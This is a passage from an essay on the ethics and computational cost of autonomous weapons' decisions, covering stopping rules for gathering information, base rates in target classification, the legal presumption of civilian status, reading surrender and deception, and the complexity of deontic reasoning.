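However, the proofs concern the best possible plan and how the computation grows in the worst case. If each sensor gives a yes-or-no result, a robot with five sensors and time to use two of them has only 80 sequences of sensor choices and results to consider. A robot with twenty sensors and time to use ten has nearly 700 trillion, although a good program could merge many of these. A robot with only seconds to act will usually have time to use few sensors, which limits the planning it must do.

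The robot can also settle for a plan that is good but not the best. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning may do worse than none, because a good reasoner would reach the same solution without the extra computation. "Myopic" metareasoning, which considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation, can do better than both. Loui stops the regress by giving up on finding the best answer at the highest level, where "one has to take one's chances". He leaves designers to calculate in advance which search strategies are good and which are bad.

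These methods stop the regress, but they depend on the possibilities in the robot's model. If the model doesn't include a field hospital in the school, the formula assigns no value to looking for one, and the robot will conclude that it has looked enough.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to language models in *Value of Information*, where a model must decide whether to act on an incomplete request or ask the user a question first. They criticise fixed confidence thresholds for needing to be tuned for each task, and other methods for ignoring how much is at stake. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A battlefield robot could use it to decide when to consult its commander, but people in the street have less reason than customers to answer its questions truthfully.

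Designers can also train a model to decide when to stop gathering information. *CaRT* (2025) describes language models that choose at each step whether to gather more information or give a final answer, for instance in medical diagnosis. But a model may judge its evidence correctly and still not act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged their search results useless and kept searching. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, each further useless result made the model one or two percentage points less likely to answer. When the software around the model enforced a stopping rule, each useless result made an answer 15 to 17 percentage points more likely. These findings favour putting the stopping rule in a separate component, as Arkin did with the rules for firing.

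### What a certainty of 95 per cent means

Under the governor's certainty threshold, which seems to be a simpler test, the robot has enough information if it is at least, say, 95 per cent certain that the target is a combatant. But no sensor can supply this figure by itself. In an invented example, a market holds 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians.

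The classifier flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, only 19 are combatants, so a flag is right about 28 per cent of the time. A robot that fired at everyone the classifier flagged would shoot more than twice as many civilians as combatants. The result changes with the make-up of the crowd, although the classifier stays the same:

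| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The classifier's flags are right 95 per cent of the time only if the base rate, the share of combatants in the crowd, is about half. That might be true of the images its designers used to train it, but it is unlikely in a market. To make flags 95 per cent reliable in the crowd with 20 combatants, the designers would have to cut false alarms from 49 to one, or about 0.1 per cent of civilians. Conitzer and Sandholm's gold test has a milder form of the same weakness. It is right 14 times out of 15, but a positive result means only a two-thirds chance of gold, because gold is rare.

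A computer can easily do the arithmetic, but it lacks the base rate it needs. Intelligence reports may supply an estimate, but the true rate can vary from street to street and change within an hour. If the estimate is poor, the robot will report the wrong level of certainty, and it will not be able to detect the error from the camera image.

Looking again helps if the errors in each look are independent. In the market with 20 combatants, a second flag on the same person would raise the chance that he is a combatant from 28 to 88 per cent, and a third would raise it to over 99 per cent. But repeated looks often share a cause of error. If the classifier mistakes a porter's metal pole for a rifle, it will probably do so again from the next angle, and the robot's confidence will rise even though the second image adds little information. Another kind of evidence, such as a report from someone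 who knows the porter, would be more informative than ten more images.

### Restraint as the default

The main reply is that the robot can hold fire unless it has enough evidence that the target is lawful, so it doesn't have to resolve its doubts. This default tells the robot what to do when time runs out. It also removes much of the reward for ignorance in Asimov's amended law, since a robot without a camera would have less evidence to justify an attack and so would be allowed to attack less often.

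The laws of war contain a version of this default. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have ratified, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a school, house, place of worship or similar building for military action, attackers must presume that it is not. The treaty also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An attacker therefore cannot avoid the rule by declining to look, although "feasible" leaves room for argument about how long to keep looking.

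The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and until 2023 the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that any such presumption existed. The department reversed this position on 31 July 2023 and added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to the announcement reproduced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. They may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on the information they have and take feasible precautions. PolicyRisk's *Law of Armed Conflict*, a reference page updated in May 2026, lists the 2023 revision as current.

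Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses the US Defense Department under Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards behind this rule by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that US forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since the cuts, and that the department may partly restore the programme. The timing alone does not prove that the cuts caused these deaths, but a presumption that depends on the available information protects fewer people when fewer staff collect that information.

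A robot would also need to determine how much doubt is too much. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt, writing in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the West Point blog Articles of War, calls a single threshold of certainty an oversimplification. He thinks attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians. The Manual also lists the time and resources available and the risk to friendly forces as factors. Schmitt grants that this sounds complicated, but says disciplined attackers usually do it intuitively. A robot's designer has to turn that intuition into something a machine can compute.

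Decision theory suggests one way to do so. Suppose that hitting a combatant is worth V and that hitting a civilian by mistake is a loss of H. If p is the chance that the target is a combatant, an attack has a positive expected value only if:

p > H / (H + V)

If a mistake is 19 times as bad as a correct hit is good, p must exceed 95 per cent. If it is four times as bad, p must exceed 80 per cent. In the market with 200 combatants, where flags are right 83 per cent of the time, the lower ratio would allow the robot to fire at flagged people and the higher one would not. The law doesn't specify a ratio, so people would have to choose one. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, writes in the same *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and complains that the Manual doesn't state what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. A programmer has to specify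 that degree, although an experienced officer can work without a stated standard.

### Doubts the robot does not have

Restraint protects people only if the robot detects its own uncertainty about them. In the market, a classifier that reports 95 per cent certainty when the true figure is 28 per cent gives the robot no reason to hold back. The robot also has no reason to hold back when its old map omits the hospital, or when nobody thought to check the school. It is most dangerous in these cases because it appears to have enough information.

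Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, argue in another post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series that the Protocol's rule applies only once there are mixed indications about a target. They criticise the US version for making civilian status the starting point even before any doubt has arisen. For a robot, however, the broader version is an advantage because it protects anyone the robot has not yet classified, and a designer can implement it by requiring positive evidence before every attack.

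Positive evidence can still mislead. Schmitt mentions a person with digging tools beside a road, who may be burying a bomb or a farmer on his way to work. Suppose the robot sees him digging at two in the morning on a road that convoys use. The available information indicates a bomb. But if farmers in the district dig irrigation channels at night because the days are too hot, the robot has the wrong answer. The presumption will not save the man unless the robot knows about this custom or suspects that it might be missing information like this.

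Designers can help the robot notice some gaps in its information by giving it a checklist. Before an attack, it might have to confirm that surveyors have updated the map within the past month, that its classifier has been accurate in similar places, and that someone with local knowledge has reviewed the mission. If it can't confirm an item, it holds fire. The checklist would catch the old map and might catch the farmers' custom, but because of the qualification problem it could never include everything that might go wrong. It also works only if the answers are accurate. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, who write on technology and the laws of war, ask in Articles of War who is responsible for the accuracy of commercial satellite data, and whether commanders can be expected to know how to question it. An enemy who tampers with the data can cause the robot to treat false information as reliable.

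### When holding fire causes harm

Restraint can also let people come to harm when the robot has a duty to protect them. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to allow harm through inaction, but a robot following that rule might have to intervene constantly against small risks and never get its own work done. Asimov therefore considered a law without the inaction clause. Lin and colleagues point out that a robot under this law could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a non-combatant walk into the line of fire, and let the gun continue. A default of restraint avoids this case if it requires the robot to stop firing whenever a new doubt arises, but it doesn't help when the danger comes from someone else.

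Critics of the US presumption make a similar point about soldiers. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both civilians and soldiers. One reason civilians might suffer, given in the earlier *Manual* that Nasu and Watts quote, is that enemies who expect attackers to hesitate have more to gain from hiding among civilians. The argument applies at least as strongly to robots, because an enemy who learned exactly what makes a robot hold fire could create those conditions every time.

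When only the robot is in danger, it can wait longer than a soldier before acting, because a wrong guess would lose only equipment. A patrol robot could let a suspicious man come close enough for it to see what he is carrying. This makes restraint a good answer to the computational objection for many missions.

The advantage disappears when the robot is guarding people. Suppose a truck speeds towards a field hospital and ignores the robot's warnings. The driver may be a bomber, or he may be bringing in a wounded child. If the robot fires, it may kill them both, and if it holds fire, everyone in the hospital may die. Neither choice is safe enough to serve as a default, so the robot has only the few seconds before the truck arrives to estimate how likely it is that the truck is carrying a bomb.

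## Reading intentions: surrender, disguise and deception

Whether the robot at the field hospital should fire on the speeding truck depends on what the driver intends, which no sensor can measure. Wallach wanted a moral machine to know about human psychology. In war, a robot would need that knowledge outside emergencies too, because some of the rules it would have to apply refer to people's purposes.

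### The medic with the knife

Lin and colleagues pose their case for a robot that obeys Asimov's First Law, and so may not stand by while a human comes to harm. The robot sees someone holding a knife over a fallen fighter. It should leave a medic alone, but it should stop an enemy who is about to kill a wounded man. To tell treatment from attack, it would have to work out:

- whether the man on the ground is alive;
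- whether the other person is a medic, which an armband suggests but does not prove, since anyone can put one on;
- what the knife is for, such as cutting away a sleeve to reach a wound;
- what the person holding it believes, because a medic who thinks the man is choking may cut into his throat to open an airway;
- whether the rule against harm has an exception for such a cut.

Knowing which side each person is on would not be enough, because medics also treat enemy wounded. Lin and colleagues add that the robot's knowledge would need regular updates. If one army began to disguise its fighters as medics, the robot could no longer assume that anyone wearing a medic's armband was a medic.

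A robot that follows the laws of war has less interpreting to do, because those laws do not oblige it to rescue everyone in danger. But they protect the enemy's medical staff, so the robot must still distinguish a medic bending over a body from a rifleman taking a dead comrade's ammunition.

Much of the evidence of a person's intentions is visible. A medic opens a bag, presses on the wound and puts on gloves, and a program could learn to associate these actions with treatment without any theory of psychology. The associations fail when someone imitates a medic.

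### Rules that refer to purposes

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Rules of engagement commonly let troops fire in self-defence at someone who shows "hostile intent", which roughly means he is about to use force against them.

Purpose also matters for civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*, a page from an organisation that promotes the recording of war deaths, gives three conditions that an act must meet:

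- it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to harm protected people or property;
- it causes this harm directly, in one step;
- it is "specifically designed" to support one side to the detriment of the other.

The last condition concerns the purpose of the act, regardless of how the person feels about it. A driver who hates the war and only wants his wages can still meet it. A robot therefore does not need to identify his motives, but it does need to connect his actions with a military plan it cannot observe.

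The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on these conditions in 2009, and its examples show that a camera may not reveal whether a civilian is taking a direct part. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly is, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, and the trucks may look identical. In another example, a woman repeatedly peeked into a building where troops were sheltering, to show the attackers where they were. The experts whom the ICRC consulted thought her status depended on how important her information was to the attack. A mother looking for a lost child might behave in the same way. Another woman hid two fighters behind her billowing robe while they fired. Civilians who voluntarily shield fighters like this may be taking a direct part, but the robot's video might look the same if the fighters had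 forced her to stand there.

### Defining a civilian

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), argues that programmers cannot get a usable definition of a civilian from the law. The instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" works only if the computer has a precise test for who is a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who do not belong to the armed forces or to certain other groups of fighters. This definition gives a recognition program no features to look for.

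A program that could recognise every combatant could label everyone else a civilian, so a negative definition is not a problem in itself. The rule on doubt already requires attackers to do much the same. But being a combatant depends on membership and conduct, which may not show in a person's appearance. Uniforms make membership visible, and Sharkey grants that in a war where every fighter wore one, a robot might cause no worse problems than ordinary bombardment. His argument is strongest for insurgencies, where he says a robot would need a theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's intentions and predict their behaviour. He mentions children whom fighters force to carry empty rifles, and insurgents who are burying their dead.

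He repeats the argument in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), which he wrote with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They add that telling people apart as well as humans do "may prove computationally intractable". They cite an earlier article of his for this but no formal result, so the remark adds little to the case that the computational load is impossible. They also expected machines to achieve only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. That looks too pessimistic, since the philosopher Nathan Wood reports in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Better vision would not help with the children, however, because the robot could identify the rifle correctly and still be wrong about the child.

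Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello reached a more cautious conclusion in a 2012 chapter on robotic warfare. Bello had helped write the proposal for a robot that acts only on proofs of permissibility, so he was not opposed to explicit rules. He and Guarini place battlefields on a spectrum. Where there are no civilians, a robot can assume that everyone it meets is a combatant, without working out anyone's intentions. In a town it must find out who is fighting, which often means attributing intentions to people.

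Guarini and Bello doubt that a robot without emotions could predict people's behavior as humans do, by drawing on its own mental states. Someone who has been terrified can guess that a man running from an explosion is fleeing rather than attacking. But a machine that feels no fear might still make that guess after learning from thousands of examples how frightened people move. Guarini and Bello warn against expecting much benefit from robots in places with many civilians until the technology has advanced much further. Wood points out that critics often use their argument to support the stronger claim that robots cannot comply with the law at all.

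### An operator who lies

A robot may also have to judge the people on its own side. Briggs takes up this problem in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, where he lets the robot among the soda-can towers understand speech. The operator starts to lie to the robot because it still refuses to knock down the red tower and its programmers have blocked the trick with the movement commands.

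The first talking robot, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), is built on the assumption that whatever the operator tells it is true. The assumption comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation try not to say things they believe to be false. It suits a ticket-booking system, whose customers rarely have a reason to lie. But when the operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, the robot drives into the tower. GI-1 stores beliefs about towers but none about the operator's beliefs, so it cannot represent the possibility that he is lying.

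The next model, GI-2, can test its own sensors and relies on them over what it is told. The operator now falsely says that the owner gave him the red tower just before the experiment, and GI-2 knocks it down. Better sensors would not have exposed the lie, because ownership depends on what people have agreed and, unlike colour, cannot be seen. An armed robot would be in the same position if its commander falsely said that the men in a house had joined the enemy.

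The last model, GI/PS-1 (the PS stands for "paranoid skeptic"), stops believing anything the operator says once he gives an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people. A user who has forgotten which tower is which cannot explain the mistake, because the robot treats ignorance as malice and no longer accepts explanations. The model is also less secure than the story suggests, because an operator who lied about owning the tower before giving any order would never trigger its suspicion.

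Briggs says that to tell a mistake from bad intent, the robot must establish whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. The robot could warn him that going straight will knock over the red tower and see whether he withdraws the command, but it would then be judging his honesty from his own statements. Briggs offers no full solution, but he points to work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be lying to obtain painkillers. A doctor can form rival explanations, such as ignorance or ill intent, and test them against what the patient says.

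Designers have an easier remedy when someone else knows the facts. The robot could ask the tower's owner, and an army could require a second officer to confirm who is in the house. Either check settles the disputed fact without requiring the robot to work out what its operator is thinking. Checking is less useful with a stranger in the street, because there may be nobody to ask.

### Beliefs about beliefs

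Deception adds to the computational load because the robot has to consider what people want it to believe. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) finds three intentions in a genuine surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control. He intends the enemy to perceive this. He also intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent. Sparrow includes this last intention because a genuine surrender works somewhat like a promise, in that giving the sign is enough to turn a lawful target into a protected person.

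Suppose a soldier walks out of a ruined house with his hands up. He may be surrendering, or he may be using the same gesture to deceive the robot about his plans. If his army has used this trick before, even a sincere soldier may expect the robot to doubt him, so he takes off his jacket to show that he is not wearing a bomb. A liar who expects the same doubt also takes off his jacket, but hides a grenade elsewhere. The robot is now reasoning about what the soldier thinks it believes, and it learns less from the missing jacket than it would have if neither man had anticipated its doubts.

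The number of such beliefs grows quickly. Five people in a courtyard have five beliefs about whether the surrender is real. Each person may also have a belief about what each of the other four thinks, which makes 20 more, and another level adds 80. A robot can ignore most of these beliefs, because they would not change whether it should fire. Designers could also limit the robot to two levels, although an enemy who learned of the limit could plan a deception that needed three.

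Sparrow describes a further difficulty when a unit that has feigned surrender signals surrender again. Before attacking, the robot would have to be confident that it had read the first signal correctly and that the soldiers had the same dishonest purpose this time. Most robots also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrendered to a robot may rightly take up arms again if no human troops arrive to capture them within a reasonable time. Fighters who return to battle may therefore look treacherous when they have done nothing wrong.

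### Judging by conduct

Wood replies that the law does not require this mind-reading. A surrendering soldier has to signal his intention clearly, and his enemies have no duty to "divine the secret intentions" behind the signal. Soldiers can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out. Pilots can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. These signs protect only people who stop fighting, so a man who waves a white flag while shooting remains a target. Wood says, without giving error rates, that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and he cites reports that South Korean sentry weapons can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

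If a robot accepts every clear sign of surrender, it can ignore the nested beliefs. Sparrow warns that an enemy can exploit this policy by surrendering whenever the robot is about to attack and fighting again after it has moved on. The robot could keep watch until troops arrive, but then a few soldiers with a white flag could keep it there for hours.

The robot must also know which signs count as surrender, and these vary between countries and types of unit. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, which Sparrow thinks a robot could recognise. He expects infantry to be harder, because the robot must recognise what people are doing as well as who they are. Computer vision has improved since he wrote in 2015, but better vision does not enable a robot to interpret an unfamiliar gesture.

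Wood proposes two observable tests for civilians who may be fighting: whether a person is armed, and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, such as pointing it at friendly troops or protected people. He admits that these tests miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone, and people who carry supplies or lay bombs. His cautious robot would treat them all as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise, so it would spare the woman peeking into the building even if the troops inside died because of her.

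Wood thinks a robot that used these tests would be unlikely to attack people whom the law protects. But a shopkeeper who aims a rifle at armed looters is not taking part in hostilities if he uses only the force he needs to defend himself against unlawful violence. He still appears to meet both tests, because he is armed and aiming at other civilians. Only his purpose distinguishes him from a gunman attacking a market. The designer could protect the shopkeeper by restricting the tests to weapons aimed at friendly troops, but the robot would then do nothing about the gunman. A frightened child who pointed an empty rifle at the troops would meet even the narrower tests.

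### Targets without intentions

Intentions matter less when the target is an object. Wood observes that much of the fighting between regular armies is directed at equipment, and that a tank or a radar station is a target because of what it is. There is no innocent version of an incoming missile. The naval engineer John Canning drew a general policy from this, which was to "let machines target other machines". Sharkey answers that a robot usually cannot hit a weapon without hitting the person using it. He pictures a robot killing a little girl who points her ice cream at it, and an enemy placing weapons on a hospital roof. These are failures of recognition and context, which a better understanding of minds would not prevent. The same is true of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar signals. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* points out that the Harpy does not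 take into account whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft post or a school.

Robots that target crewed vehicles still have to read intentions, because a crew can surrender. Sparrow considers fitting military units with radio beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal, which a machine could detect without interpreting anyone's behaviour. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier, let alone militias. Robots would also have to recognise the older signs of surrender unless armies stopped accepting them, in which case a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a robot.

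Human soldiers also misread people, despite a lifetime of practice. Sharkey recounts Seymour Hersh's report that the CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, who were later said to be local men looking for scrap metal.

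## The cost of inference in deontic reasoning

Even a robot that knows every relevant fact about a scene, including who is a civilian, what each action will do, and what the people around it intend, still has to work out which actions its rules permit. Lin and colleagues called the computational load "impossible" without calculating it. Other researchers have calculated parts of it, and their results range from problems that take a handful of steps to problems that no computer can solve.

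### Measuring the difficulty of a problem

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by counting the steps a program needs to solve it and checking how fast that number grows as the problem gets bigger. The philosopher Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). One customer takes every ingredient that tastes good by itself, so she checks each ingredient once. Another wants the best possible salad, and because two good ingredients can taste terrible together, he has to consider every combination. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of combinations. The times below assume a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

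| Ingredients | Checking each one | Checking each pair | Checking every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 steps | 45 steps | 1,023 steps (a millionth of a second) |
| 30 | 30 steps | 435 steps | 1.07 billion steps (about a second) |
| 60 | 60 steps | 1,770 steps | 1.15 billion billion steps (about 37 years) |

Checking ingredients one at a time or in pairs takes polynomial time, but checking every combination takes exponential time. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could check every combination of only ten more ingredients in the same time.

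Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory they require:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which are the tractable ones.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes far longer.
- Co-NP contains those for which it can check the evidence for a "no", such as a counterexample, in polynomial time.
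- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- Undecidable problems have no algorithm that answers correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any problem that is complete for NP, co-NP or PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe there is none. These labels describe the worst case, so a program may still solve many individual problem instances quickly.

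### The golden rule

Stenseke applies these measures to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Like Kant's formula of universal law, it covers every situation in a single sentence.

In the simplest version, the agent asks whether it would accept an action from someone else, given its own preferences. With n possible actions and p preferences, this takes n × p steps, so an agent with two actions and five preferences needs ten steps. The check is quick, but it gives bad answers when people want different things. In an example that goes back to Kant, a judge could never send a criminal to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to go to prison.

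A better version uses the preferences of everyone else. With n actions, p preferences per person and o other people, the number of steps is n × p × o. Stenseke calculates that an agent choosing between two actions would need 80 billion steps to consider five preferences for each of the world's 8 billion people. A processor performing a billion steps a second would finish in 80 seconds. A robot at a checkpoint with 200 people around it would need 2,000 steps. Getting the information would be much harder, since each step uses a fact about how one action affects one preference of one person. Stenseke assumes that the agent knows all these facts perfectly, and he points out that the extra time is small compared with the extra knowledge the agent needs.

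The most demanding version requires agents to behave in general as they would like others to behave in general. Stenseke gives no step count for it because the count would depend on each agent's capabilities and what it expects of the others.

Predicting what people will do quickly adds computation when those people are also trying to predict the robot. In one standard method, the robot predicts a person's next move by solving that person's decision problem. That problem includes the person's model of the robot, which may in turn include a model of the person, and so on to a fixed depth. Stenseke gives the example of four models at each of four levels, which produces 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 decision problems, each PSPACE-complete. People seem to cope by stopping early. Across a large set of experimental games, players reasoned to an average depth of about 1.5 levels, and simulated players of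 rock-paper-scissors gained little from going beyond two.

An agent could also try to calculate which rules would be best if everyone followed them. Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Finding or even approximating the equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard. Stenseke thinks it may be easier to design systems in which people already have good reason to follow the rules, as drivers do with traffic lights. A robot bound by the laws of war does not need to make these calculations, because states have already negotiated the rules.

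### Duties and consequences in a plan

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, or plans. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) works out how hard it is to judge a finished plan under six ethical principles. Its model lists the facts of a situation and what each action changes, and gives every action and fact a number for how good or bad it is. A program must then determine whether a given plan is permissible.

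| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | it contains no action that is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any harm that exists at the end | Co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that exists at the end was a means to its goal | Co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, aims at something good and nothing bad, and does more good than harm | Co-NP-complete |
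| Asimov's First Law | no other plan would have avoided any harm that exists at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no plan could lead to a better outcome | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test looks up one number for each action, so a plan with 50 actions takes 50 look-ups. Stenseke reports that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in a journal version published in 2020, classified two forms of deontology as linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

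The do-no-harm test takes longer because the program must check what happens when it leaves out combinations of actions. Suppose a robot fires two shells at a house, and either would kill the man inside. If the program leaves out one shell, the man still dies, so neither shot seems to make a difference. He survives only if the program leaves out both, which shows that the plan killed him. A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations to leave out, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

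A utilitarian program has to compare a plan's outcome with every outcome that any plan could reach. To prove how hard this is, Lindner and colleagues start with an arbitrary planning problem and add two actions. One earns a point immediately, and the other earns a second point only after the original problem's goal has been reached. A plan that earns one point is permissible only if the original problem has no solution. A program that could judge plans by the utilitarian test could therefore also determine whether any given planning problem has a solution, a task that is PSPACE-complete.

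Asimov's law is just as hard because it too requires searching through all the alternatives. It can also forbid every option. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the robot diverts it towards one, then whichever the robot chooses, it could have prevented the resulting harm by choosing differently, so neither choice is permissible.

In this model, duty-based checks take less computation than utilitarian ones if the duties concern kinds of action. A duty not to cause harm takes more computation to check, and a duty to prevent all avoidable harm is in the same complexity class as utilitarianism. The laws of war contain duties of different kinds. A robot can check a ban on poison by looking at its own plan, but it has to compare alternatives to find the least harmful way to attack a convoy.

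Not every analysis finds duties easier to compute. In an early study of how hard it is to evaluate actions, Reynolds (2005) found that both consequentialist and duty-based evaluation take exponential time in the worst case. This need not contradict the Freiburg result, because a complexity result applies to one formalisation of a problem, and a moral theory can be formalised in many ways. Stenseke concludes that there is no straightforward answer to whether deontology is computationally simpler, and that the common view that it is simpler is often false.

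Stenseke also discusses evidence from psychology, including an experiment in which doing another mental task at the same time slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements. He notes that this does not prove that deontology as a theory takes less computation. People may be recalling verdicts they learned long ago.

The Freiburg program also relies on stored verdicts. Its deontological check is fast because a person has already assigned a moral value to every action. In the trolley examples, Lindner and colleagues labelled pulling a lever as neutral and pushing a man off a bridge as bad. They deliberately allow an action to count as neutral even if all its effects are bad, so if a designer labelled "fire missile" as neutral, the check would quickly approve a strike that massacred people. Labels also depend on circumstances, since firing at a soldier and firing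 at a civilian can be the same movement. A Kantian machine that had to derive the labels itself would face a much harder problem, which is undecidable in Olson's logic.

All these results are about judging an existing plan. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete in general, even for a robot with no ethics. If the robot's duties only rule out certain actions, it can remove those actions and plan with the rest, so the duties add almost nothing to the work it has to do anyway. A utilitarian robot can't stop when it finds a plan that reaches its goal, because it must also establish that no other plan has a better outcome.

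### Choosing a logic for duties

How much computation a robot needs also depends on the logic its designers use. Deontic logic is usually a form of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In this form, an action is obligatory if the agent performs it in every acceptable version of the situation. Stenseke's survey suggests that the more such a logic can express, the harder it is to reason in.

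Checking whether a formula is true in one fully described situation takes linear time in basic modal logic. Establishing that it is true in every possible situation is PSPACE-complete in several standard systems. Arkin's governor does only the easier task when it checks whether each prohibition applies to the current target. Determining whether two rules could ever conflict is the harder task, but designers can work on it before the mission.

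A designer may want a richer language that can state, for instance, what will be true after the robot runs a particular program. Propositional dynamic logic can express this, but deciding whether one of its formulas can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. "Seeing to it that" logic can distinguish a robot that brings something about from one that merely lets it happen, but whether a formula can be true is undecidable in a fragment of this logic that logicians use to express obligations. Engineers can still use such languages to analyse software in advance, but these results are a good reason not to use them in a robot that has two seconds to decide.

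Other logics are tractable. Stenseke cites a defeasible deontic logic that Guido Governatori and colleagues published in 2013. In a defeasible logic, stronger rules override weaker ones. As an illustration, a robot might have these rules, each of which overrides the one before:

1. If a person is an enemy fighter, the robot may attack.
2. If the person has surrendered, the robot must not attack.
3. If the person has started shooting again, the robot may attack.

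When a fighter has surrendered and is standing still, the first two rules apply and the third does not, so the robot must hold fire. It can reach this verdict without considering every possible situation. Governatori's logic also distinguishes weak permission, which holds unless a rule forbids the action, from strong permission, which holds only if a rule explicitly permits it. Strong permission is safer for an armed robot because it does not allow an action just because nobody thought to forbid it.

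The logic is tractable partly because it can express only simple statements and their negations, without "every" or "some". Designers can get around this limit by copying each rule for each person the robot detects. With 200 rules and 50 people, that makes 10,000 copies, or about 500,000 if every rule relates one person to another. A processor can handle either number. The method becomes impractical only if single rules relate many people at once, which is unusual in rules of engagement.

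Stenseke raises a further problem about the meaning of moral words. A word such as "generous" both describes an act and praises it, and philosophers disagree about whether the two can be separated. If they can, the robot can treat moral terms like any others, without added complexity. Stenseke also considers a sceptical view based on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. He suggests by analogy that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what its terms mean.

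The analogy is weak because Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must work for all programs, whereas people who disagree about a word can settle on a definition for one purpose. The governor's designers did this when they replaced harm to cultural property with distance from a landmark.

### The work that rules save until later

A robot could in principle act morally with almost no computation if its designers stored the right action for every situation and the robot looked it up. Stenseke points out that this works only if the robot recognises the situation correctly and the stored action is right in every instance of it. This method also saves computing time by using more memory. If 60 yes-or-no facts can matter, there are more than a billion billion situations, and storing one byte for each would fill over a million one-terabyte drives.

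General rules compress such a table, since one line can forbid attacks on hospitals at any hour and in any weather. But someone must first have checked that the rule gives acceptable results in all those situations. Stenseke concludes that rules are efficient at run time only if people have already gathered the knowledge behind them, or a machine has done the reasoning or learning that produced them. He warns against "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that a rule must be good because it has survived. A robot that never compares its rules with alternatives saves time, but it cannot discover that another rule would have spared more people.

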